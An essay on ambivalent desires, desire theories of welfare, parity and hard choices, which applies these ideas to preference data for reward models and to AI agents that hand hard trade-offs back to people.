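The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Feldman and Hazlett support with three observations. People criticise a sadist for wanting others to suffer. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, people struggle to understand a man who wants a saucer of mud until he explains what is good about it. A person can come to want krill oil because she believes it is good for her health.

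The third step fits well with theories on which wanting something consists in its appearing good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) raises the difficulty for these theories that rats seem to want to get away from cats without having any notion of goodness. But the step is about when a desire is fitting, not what desires are, so rats are not a counterexample to it.

Feldman and Hazlett go further and claim that someone who wanted only to have a child would be insensitive to what is good about not having one. This is harder to accept. Too many things are good in some way for anyone to want them all, and a man who has never wanted children may fully understand why other people do. The argument shows that both of the woman's desires are appropriate, but not that everyone in her position should have both.

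The philosopher P. S. Greenspan defended conflicting emotions in 1980 on different grounds. In her view, a belief must fit all the evidence, but an emotion needs only adequate reasons in its favor. Feldman and Hazlett object that this would make each desire a response to an arbitrary selection of the reasons. Some people do want foie gras only while they aren't thinking about the goose, but the woman considers all the reasons at once and still wants both.

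### When it is reasonable not to judge

Two fitting desires aren't enough to make ambivalence reasonable. If an éclair is delicious but poisoned, it is fitting to want to eat it, but anyone can see that it is better not to. Feldman and Hazlett describe four situations in which a person can reasonably decline to judge:

- The options seem equally good.
- There seems to be no fact about which is better, because the values involved can't be compared.
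- She can't tell which is better, and nobody could reasonably expect her to.
- One option would change her values so much that she has no stable standard for comparing them.

The first situation gives little reason to preserve a conflict, because someone who judges two options equal has already decided how they compare, and a reward model can represent the tie by giving both the same score. The second situation depends on a disputed claim about value. The philosopher Ruth Chang has proposed a further possibility, parity, in which two options are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

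Most people deciding whether to have a child are probably in the third situation. Their ambivalence is reasonable only while finding out more would be too difficult or take too long, and a month of looking after a baby nephew might end it. The fourth situation is harder to resolve, because even if the woman learned more about parenthood, she would still not know whether to judge it by her current values or by those she would have as a mother.

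### Hidden rankings and wholehearted people

Frank Jackson argued in 1985 that some apparent conflicts conceal a settled, consistent ranking. A lecturer would like wine with dinner, but if he drinks it he won't be able to mark a set of exercises afterwards. He ranks an evening of marking first, one with wine second, and one with neither last. He "wants" the wine only in the sense that he would rather have it than not if he isn't going to mark.

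Many everyday conflicts may work this way, including Richardson's (2004) example, in *Thinking about Conflicts of Desire*, of choosing between a family estate car and a sporty two-seater. A buyer can rank the estate car first and still count the two-seater's speed in its favour. Feldman and Hazlett accept Jackson's account of the wine but see no reason to extend it to every case, since the woman ranks parenthood neither above nor below the alternative.

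The woman's eventual choice wouldn't show that she had a hidden ranking all along, because she has to do one thing or the other and so will choose even if she has no ranking. A defender of hidden rankings could argue that people don't always know their own preferences and that her choice will reveal hers. But if whatever she chooses counts as evidence of a hidden ranking, her choice can't test whether she has one.

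Harry Frankfurt thought that people should aim to be wholehearted. On his account, a person identifies with a desire when, roughly, she approves of it and wants it to move her to act. An addict who has decided to quit, for example, doesn't identify with his craving. An ambivalent person identifies with conflicting desires, and she becomes wholehearted by permanently siding with one of them. Frankfurt accepted that ambivalence is sometimes reasonable but thought it "never desirable as such or for its own sake".

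Feldman and Hazlett reply that taking sides may only change the form of the struggle. If the woman dismisses her wish to stay childless as fear of the unknown, she may still feel it, but as something alien to her. If she is committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line, taking sides can also betray one of those values, while being on both sides is true to who she is.

These replies show that becoming wholehearted has drawbacks, but the benefits may come later. A mother may bring up her child better, and more happily, once she stops asking whether she should have had one. Ambivalence could therefore be the right attitude while she is deciding and still become a burden afterward.

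Feldman and Hazlett also suggest that wholehearted people miss the reasons on the other side. That doesn't follow from their definitions, under which the addict is wholehearted but still has contrary desires. A mother can be sure that she chose well and still see the value of an uninterrupted night's sleep. It also doesn't follow from their argument that emotional conflict is often something to seek out and celebrate, since people don't seek out grief even though it is a fitting response to a death.

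### Regret after the choice

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams compared conflicts between desires with conflicts between beliefs. Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves at 9:00 and that it leaves after her friend's 9:10 train. When she notices that these can't both be true, she checks the timetable and drops the mistaken belief, with no reason to regret losing it. But finding out that two desires can't both be satisfied doesn't show that anything is wrong with either. The desire a person doesn't act on may return when there is another chance to satisfy it, or survive as regret at not having satisfied it.

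Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire because someone can act for the best and still reasonably regret what she didn't do. For example, she can regret breaking one promise to keep a more important one. *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* connects this to his distrust of ethical theories, which are meant to eliminate conflict even though a person's motives can give her lasting reasons to do each of two incompatible things.

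The woman's regret would suggest that the desire she did not act on was for something worth having, but it does not show that she was right to withhold judgment. The father in Hare's example regretted breaking his promise of a picnic, and on Hare's view he had still chosen correctly. This matters for any record of people's choices because, while a developer can delete a vote that rested on a wrong date, a desire someone did not act on may still affect what they want next time.

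### Counting desires for and against

A reasonable desire can still make someone worse off if it goes unsatisfied. Desire theories of welfare hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so they raise a separate question about how ambivalence affects her welfare. Suppose the woman's desire for a child has strength 6 and her desire not to have one has strength 5. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich, 2023) sets out four rules for adding up desires, which give these results.

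| Rule | What it counts | Child, both desires | No child, both desires | Child, contrary desire gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Satisfied desires | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Proportionalism | Satisfied desires as a share of all desires | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Differentialism | Satisfied desires minus frustrated ones | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Anti-frustrationism | Frustrated desires, as a loss | −5 | −6 | 0 |

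The formula for differentialism is

$$W = \sum_x D(x)\,S(x) - \sum_x D(x)\,\big(1 - S(x)\big)$$

where D(x) is the strength of the desire for x, and S(x) is 1 if she gets x and 0 if she doesn't.

All four rules favour having the child. All but totalism also imply that she would be better off without the contrary desire. Under differentialism, choosing correctly is worth 2 points and losing the contrary desire is worth another 5. If she stayed childless and stopped wanting a child, she would score 5, which is more than she would score if she had a child and remained ambivalent. Getting rid of either desire therefore matters more on this theory than choosing correctly between them.

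Feldman and Hazlett doubt that it is so bad to fail to get everything one wants, since this happens to everyone. Totalism fits their view to the extent that it doesn't count frustrated desires at all. But it also implies that acquiring a strong desire that has no hope of being satisfied doesn't make a person any worse off.

The result also depends on when the subtraction happens. Hemmerich notes that if someone has several desires or aversions towards the same thing, a theorist could first combine them into one net strength. The woman would then want a child with strength 1. Under proportionalism, she would get a perfect score if she had one, the same as if she had never been torn.

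### Attraction and aversion

Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, denies that failing to get what one wants is bad in itself. In one example, Jason has always wanted to be an architect but lacks the talent. Never becoming one is bad for him only if he is averse to it. If it doesn't bother him at all, he misses a benefit but suffers no harm. Kelley argues that desire theorists already think nothing can be good for a person if she is indifferent to it, so they should also accept that nothing can be bad for her unless she has a negative attitude towards it.

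Pallies (2022), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, reaches a similar view by comparing his desire to be on television with his desire not to be covered in ants. Being on television would make his day, but he hardly minds that it never happens. Being covered in ants would be awful, but he gains almost nothing from walking to work without ants on him. The two desires could not differ in this way if each had a single strength that determined both how good it is to satisfy and how bad it is to frustrate. Pallies therefore separates attractions, which are good to satisfy, from aversions, which are bad to frustrate.

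On this view, the woman's welfare depends on what kind of attitudes she has. In each row of the next table, her attitude in favour of having a child has strength 6 and her attitude against having one has strength 5. The last column shows how much welfare she would gain by losing the attitude against, if she has the child.

| In favour | Against | Child | No child | Gain from losing the contrary attitude |
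|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn to parenthood | Dreads parenthood | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Drawn to parenthood | Drawn to another life | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Dreads childlessness | Dreads parenthood | −5 | −6 | 5 |
| Dreads childlessness | Drawn to another life | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Having the child is better by one point in every row, but her welfare varies widely between rows. Losing the contrary attitude helps her only if it is a dread of parenthood. If it is an attraction to another life, the theory gives her no reason to want it gone. But if she becomes a mother, she may come to regret missing that other life. This regret is an aversion, and if its strength is 2, her total in the second row falls from 6 to 4.

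Wayne Sumner objects that wanting it not to rain is the same as being averse to rain. Kelley replies that someone having a picnic in a place where it rains almost every day may want a dry afternoon and be delighted to get one, but not be bothered by rain. Kelley also borrows an example from Timothy Schroeder, in which Adam arrives on time. A friend who wanted him to be punctual is delighted, and one who was averse to his being late is relieved. Both friends might have done the same things to get him there, so a record of their choices would not distinguish them.

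Shelly Kagan has a different worry, that the same thing could be both good and bad in itself for someone. Kelley accepts this and points out that it would be a contradiction only if the thing were both good *overall* and bad *overall*. Pallies suggests that good and bad may mix like pigments instead of cancelling like numbers. A child whom the woman wants with strength 6 and dreads with strength 5 might then rank equal to a mild treat worth 1 but still be a very different prospect.

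### Desires about a whole life

Parfit (1984) gives a reason not to measure welfare by adding up every desire in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will never run out. If welfare is satisfied desires minus frustrated ones, the addiction makes your life better, which Parfit finds implausible. Leaving out desires that people would rather not have doesn't solve the problem, because someone in agony would rather not have such a strong desire for it to stop, but the agony is still bad for her.

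Parfit prefers to count only global desires, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. This may give the woman a reason to refuse a pill that would remove her love of independence. The pill might raise her total, but she may not want a life in which a pill had changed her in that way. Global desires can also settle many smaller conflicts. A mother who longs to stay in bed at three in the morning may still prefer, overall, the life in which she has to get up.

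But whether to have a child is itself a question about her whole life. She may want a life built around a family and also want a life without one, and both desires are global. As Hemmerich points out, a theory that counts only global desires still needs a rule for adding them. If their strengths are 6 and 5, we get the same sums as before.

In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant argues that the global theory is the same as the view that welfare consists in judging one's life to be going well. Daniel Haybron objects that most people have no settled way to add up the good and bad in their lives. Plant replies that people may add these up however they like, because the theory makes each person the authority on her own life. This is little help to the woman, because she has not formed a judgment about how her life is going.

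Plant rejects the view for another reason, which is that it would let anyone have a perfect life just by deciding it was perfect. The woman could similarly end her ambivalence by declaring one life better, but she would have no more reason to believe it than before.

### Wants that change or adapt

People often want different things after they become parents. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening with *King Lear*, knowing he would be glad of whichever he chose. If only the preferences he ended up with counted, whichever evening he chose would count as the better one. He therefore also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares their strengths.

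Suppose that as a mother the woman would want family life with strength 9 and independence with strength 2. If she stayed childless, she would want independence with strength 8 and a child with strength 3. Differentialism then gives 7 for motherhood (9 − 2) and 5 for childlessness (8 − 3), so motherhood is better for her even though she would be content either way. But she has to choose before she knows these numbers, and she can't work them out from her present desires, which have strengths 6 and 5.

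Desires can also change before the choice. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell argues against measuring a desire only at the moment a person gets what she wants. Suppose the woman's desire for a child has strength 3 for nine years and strength 9 in the tenth, while the contrary desire stays at 5. The desire for a child is much stronger in the tenth year, but it averages only 3.6 over the decade, which is below the contrary desire's 5.

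Mariqueo-Russell prefers the average strength, with extra weight for desires that last, so that a passing mood doesn't outweigh a long-standing project. However, the average would be the same if the year at strength 9 had come first and the desire had then faded. Someone deciding how to spend the next twenty years has good reason to care whether her desires are growing or fading.

Other changes look more like giving up. In Hemmerich's example, Beth is in prison and badly wants to be free. She can try to escape through a tunnel, with a small risk of failure, or take a pill that removes her desire for freedom. Suppose the desire has strength 10 and the tunnel works nine times in ten. Under anti-frustrationism, the pill scores 0 and the tunnel averages −1, so Beth should take the pill. Hemmerich finds this absurd. Under differentialism, the tunnel averages 8, so she should try to escape. If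 there were no tunnel, differentialism would also favour the pill, because staying in prison with the desire scores −10.

The same thing can happen without a pill, as it did to the tenant who no longer minded being cheated. If a woman who can't afford to raise a child gradually stops wanting one, her total rises although her circumstances are no better. Kelley's theory has similar trouble, because it implies that being childless isn't bad for her if she no longer minds it, whether she found other things to live for or simply lost hope. To tell these cases apart, a desire theorist has to ask why she stopped wanting a child, as well as what she wants now.

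### What an ambivalent rater's choice reports

Suppose a developer asks the ambivalent woman to compare two replies to a user facing the same decision. One encourages the user to have a child and the other advises against it. She finds both persuasive and judges neither better, but she has to choose one, so she picks the first. Her choice doesn't show that she thought the first reply was better. It may also reflect which reasons were on her mind at the time, since ambivalent people can change which way they lean during a drive to work. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal her ambivalence either, because an indifferent person might also split her choices evenly.

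A third button marked "equally good" would misdescribe her view too, because she hasn't judged the replies equal. To preserve her conflict, the developer would have to let her say that she can't decide and ask what she sees in each reply. Her explanation could show whether she is drawn to both lives or dreads both. A user drawn to both may want help imagining each, while a user who dreads both may need practical help with whatever frightens them. The woman might also have preferred a reply that set out both sides, but her choice between the two on the screen can't show that.

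## Careers on a par and choices that no score can rank

Ruth Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that when someone judges neither of two lives better, it is often a mistake to conclude that they are equally good. Suppose a graduate is choosing between careers in law and philosophy. Law pays more, philosophy would be more pleasant, and after much thought she judges neither career better. The law firm then raises its offer by £1,000 a year. The new offer is plainly better than the old one, but she may still not think it better than philosophy, because £1,000 is too little to settle a choice between such different lives.

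Call the original law offer A, the improved one A+ and philosophy B. The small-improvement argument then has these steps:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. A and B are therefore not equally good, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between them.

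Joseph Raz made a similar argument in 1986 about careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*. Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows, and some think one of the usual relations (better, worse or equally good) does hold between the two careers.

### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

One career may be better without the graduate knowing which, plausibly because she has never practised law. But Chang describes a choice in which ignorance is unlikely. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to her now. She may find neither tastier, even after whipped cream has improved the pie. Chang suggests that the same may be true of careers, although people know much more about a pie they have just tasted than about a job they haven't started. Ignorance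 also doesn't easily explain why the raise makes no difference. If the graduate's best estimates of the two careers' value were equal, another £1,000 should make her prefer the career that offers it.

John Broome explains this by arguing that "better" is vague, like "bald". No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and perhaps there is no exact salary at which law becomes better than philosophy. After a £1,000 raise, it can still be neither true nor false that law is better.

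Broome also argues that if "better than" is vague, there can be no range of salaries at which it is simply false that either career is better. Such a range would presumably have vague boundaries. Near the lower boundary, it would be false that law is better but unclear whether philosophy is. Broome thinks this asymmetry would make philosophy better, which contradicts the assumption that it is unclear. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle behind this step.

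Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. On Raz's view, a person can use reason to rule out bad careers but has to choose among the rest by an act of will. Chang objects that if two options couldn't be compared, nobody could choose between them rationally, yet people seem to choose careers rationally all the time.

Chang's own explanation is parity. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. The sorbet is refreshing and the pie is comforting, so they differ in how good they taste, while two identical bowls of sorbet do not. Unlike equality, parity is not transitive, since philosophy is on a par with both law offers but the two law offers are not on a par with each other.

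To show that such options are comparable, Chang starts from a clearly worse option and improves it in small steps. *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot, 2008) illustrates this with two careers. One scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, and the other scores 5 and 10. A third career that scores 1 and 5 is worse than the second in both respects, so those two are comparable. Raising the third career's salary score one point at a time to 10 makes it match the first. Chang holds that such a small change in one respect can't make comparable careers incomparable, so the original two must be comparable.

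Boot replies that the comparison changes once the salary passes 5. Until then, nobody has to weigh salary against working environment, and Raz and Chang disagree about whether people can do that. Chang therefore requires a trade-off from the start of the series. But Boot argues that saying the first career is worse then already assumes that the two values can be compared, unless its advantage in salary is too small to matter.

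Boot also thinks that parity would help the graduate no more than incomparability would, since her reasons favour neither career in either case. Chang answers that the graduate can commit herself to philosophy, and that this commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it.

### The same pattern in comparison data

Suppose raters split evenly between careers A and B, 95% of them prefer A+ to A, and they still split evenly between A+ and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first result requires A and B to have equal rewards, and the second requires the reward for A+ to be log 19, or about 2.94, higher than the reward for A. The model then predicts that 95% will prefer A+ to B, but only half do. No single score per career can fit all three results. The results also fail Xing's test for Bradley–Terry rewards, because the log-odds around the loop from A+ to A to B and back to A+ sum to about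 2.94 instead of zero.

If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Share the rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to recommend either career, and a developer trains it on these rewards with β = 5. It recommends philosophy about 96% of the time before the raise and law about 96% of the time after it, even though the raise hardly affected how raters chose between the careers.

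The 95% agreement doesn't mean the raise is important, since almost everyone will take an extra £1,000 if nothing else changes. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that Bradley–Terry gives equal importance to any two improvements that people choose equally often. A trivial raise could therefore count as much as a life-changing one.

The even split between A and B does not by itself show that the careers are on a par. The table gives idealised results for three groups of raters, and its last column shows what happens when a developer asks the same rater about A and B again.

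| Raters | A over B | A+ over A | A+ over B | Same rater, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indifferent between A and B | 50% | 95% | 95% | May switch |
| Half strongly prefer each career | 50% | 95% | 50% | Rarely switches |
| All find A and B on a par | 50% | 95% | 50% | May switch, unless she has committed to one |

Adding A+ rules out general indifference, but it doesn't distinguish parity from divided opinion, because someone who loves philosophy won't change her mind for £1,000. To distinguish them, a developer needs several comparisons from each rater, or the rankings of three or more answers that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls for. If opinion is divided, nearly every rater will rank philosophy either above both law offers or below both. If raters find the careers on a par but have to rank them anyway, some will put philosophy between the two law offers.

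Limited attention could produce the same pattern. People can easily notice a raise when comparing two otherwise identical law offers, but may overlook it when one of the offers is for a different career. A developer could check this by pointing out the raise and asking again. The choices would still not show whether Chang, Raz or Broome is right. But on all three views, it is a mistake for the reward model to place philosophy at an exact point between two law salaries.

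These tests need more than the single label per pair that developers usually collect. A developer would have to write slightly improved answers and show them to the same people.

### Levi's admissible options

The graduate still has to choose a career. In an earlier book also called *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a rational choice only has to be admissible, not the best. Someone who hasn't settled how to weigh her values keeps every weighting she hasn't ruled out, and an option is admissible if it is the best available on at least one of those weightings.

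Boot's two careers can illustrate the rule. Let w be the weight on salary, so that a career's value is

$$V_w = w \times \text{salary} + (1-w) \times \text{environment}$$

and suppose the graduate accepts any w from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Career | Salary | Environment | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Law with a raise | 11 | 5 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
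| Philosophy | 5 | 10 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Civil service | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The original law offer is better than philosophy when w is above 0.5 and worse when w is below 0.5, so both careers are admissible. The raise improves law on every weighting, but philosophy still beats it when w is below about 0.45. The small-improvement pattern therefore appears even though each weighting ranks the careers completely. Law would beat philosophy on every weighting she accepts only if its salary rose above 16.7.

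The civil service is a harder case for Levi's rule. On every weighting, at least one of law and philosophy scores higher, although neither does so on all of them. The civil service is therefore never the best option, and the rule excludes it. Yet someone torn between salary and environment might reasonably want a fair amount of both. Levi allowed a concern for bad outcomes to narrow the choice, but only among options that were already admissible, so it cannot bring the civil service back. A defender could reply that if she wants a balance, the formula misdescribes her values. A formula in which each extra point of salary matters less than the last could make the civil service best.

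The rule also gives a plausible answer to a puzzle that Caspar Hare published in 2010. Suppose a coin toss will decide the graduate's career, and she can choose between two schemes.

| Scheme | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Law with a raise | Philosophy with a raise |
| Y | Philosophy | Law |

However the coin lands, she won't prefer what X gives her to what Y would have given her. But only X is certain to give her a raise, and Hare argues that she should choose X. Levi's rule also selects X, because X has the higher expected value on every weighting.

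### Losing money without a cycle

If the graduate prefers neither career and isn't indifferent between them, her preferences are incomplete. Critics argue that this can cost her money, as cyclic preferences can. Suppose she holds the law offer with the raise. Since she has no preference between philosophy and either law offer, she may swap the higher-paid law offer for philosophy, then later swap philosophy for the original law offer, losing £1,000 a year for nothing. But she doesn't have to make these swaps, whereas someone with cyclic preferences would want to make each trade.

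Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that a rational person would refuse the first swap, because it might lead to something worse than what she has and can't lead to anything she prefers. He then designs a series of proposals that exploits this caution. Suppose the person holds the law offer and knows she will receive up to four proposals, in this order. Accepting one ends the series, and refusing all four leaves her with law at no cost.

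1. She keeps law but pays £1,000.
2. She keeps law but pays £2,000.
3. She takes philosophy instead.
4. She takes philosophy instead and pays £1,000.

Suppose none of these payments is large enough to give her a preference between the careers. She works backwards from the last proposal:

- At the fourth, she might accept or refuse.
- Refusing the third might therefore leave her with philosophy minus £1,000, and can't get her anything she prefers to philosophy, so she would accept it.
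- The second is then a choice between law minus £2,000 and philosophy, and she might choose either.
- Refusing the first might therefore leave her with law minus £2,000, and can't get her anything she prefers to law minus £1,000. She accepts it and pays £1,000 for a job she could have kept for nothing.

Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that she can avoid such losses by remembering what she has turned down. Her rule would be never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already refused. After refusing to pay £1,000 for law, she won't pay £2,000 for it, and after refusing philosophy at no cost, she won't pay £1,000 for it. She can therefore safely refuse the first proposal and will end up with one of the careers without paying. The rule never requires her to act against a preference.

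Gustafsson objects that, for someone choosing a career, options she can no longer have are like sunk costs, and only her preferences among the remaining options should guide her. On this view, if she holds philosophy and has no preference between it and the original law offer, it shouldn't matter that she once held a better law offer. The best answer is that she loses nothing by following the rule, and that she has reason to care about the combined result of her choices. But Gustafsson's principle is attractive in other cases, and Thornley stresses that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions of this kind.

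The rule would complicate the data a reward model learns from. After giving up the better law offer for philosophy, the graduate will always refuse the original one, but someone with the same preferences and a different history might accept it. A developer who recorded only her last choice would wrongly conclude that she prefers philosophy.

### Returning the choice to a person

If a hard choice depends on what a person is willing to commit to, perhaps a machine should not make it. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines that recognise when options are on a par and ask for human input. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project led by Chang to build simplified versions of these machines. In its recruitment example, the system applies set criteria to job candidates and flags a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee then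 clarifies which values matter most, and its answer shapes this decision and later ones. Chang's team is also prototyping an app that takes people through the values at stake in their own hard choices.

Goodman (2021) draws a stronger conclusion in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that different conceptions of fairness can be on a par and that only people can commit to one. An AI system can apply a conception that people have chosen, but it cannot and should not make that choice.

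Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices, and attributes this to how they optimise. An agent that adds up weighted objectives gives every option a number, so it always finds one of two options better or both equal. Other agents list the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. But the choice between two options on such a list can be easy. In Wang's example, the list could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. A policy that is equally likely to choose either option doesn't show that the choice is hard either, since the agent could be uncertain or indifferent.

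This argument applies to agents with a single score. Wang suggests that a developer could instead give an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all rank one option first, the agent prefers it, and if their rankings conflict, the agent treats the choice as hard. With salary weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for example, the reward models would give conflicting rankings of law and philosophy both before and after the raise. However, someone has to decide which weights are acceptable. If they ranged only from 0.46 to 0.54, the raise would put law first in every model. The developer would also have to check that the rankings conflict because the models weight values differently, and not because some of them learned badly from the data.

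Chatbots can already tell a user that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count this as recognising a hard choice, because the chatbot is predicting text rather than weighing its own objectives. That distinction matters more for an agent acting by itself than for a graduate asking for career advice, who mainly needs an accurate account of what each career offers, whether or not the chatbot finds her choice hard.

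Wang also claims that an agent that recognised a hard choice still couldn't resolve it. For Wang, resolving a choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as a person does by reconsidering what she wants from life. Tossing a coin doesn't count, because it selects an option without creating a preference. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their own objectives as people do. Building such an agent could also be dangerous, since its objectives might drift from what people want and become harder to track.

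Chang accepts in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from February 2026, that redesigning AI systems to recognise hard choices would be expensive. Returning every hard choice to people would also cause problems. A self-driving car continually trades safety against comfort and progress. Wang points out that handing each hard trade-off to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause accidents. Even when there is time to ask, people have limited attention, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents whose unresolved tasks compete for it. Someone who gets dozens of questions a day may also start clicking whatever dismisses them, which would make the answers no better than random.

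Wang would let an agent choose at random when little is at stake, as between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang holds that two options being on a par is never enough by itself to justify tossing a coin. But she distinguishes this from outside reasons such as saving time, so she could accept a coin toss here if the user is busy.

People can also settle a trade-off once, by choosing a rule, instead of deciding every case. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel. Sharing livers more widely makes access more equal across regions, but it lengthens journeys and raises the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules, identified those that no other rule beat on every count, and left the choice among them to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a rule, a computer can rank the patients for each liver without human input.
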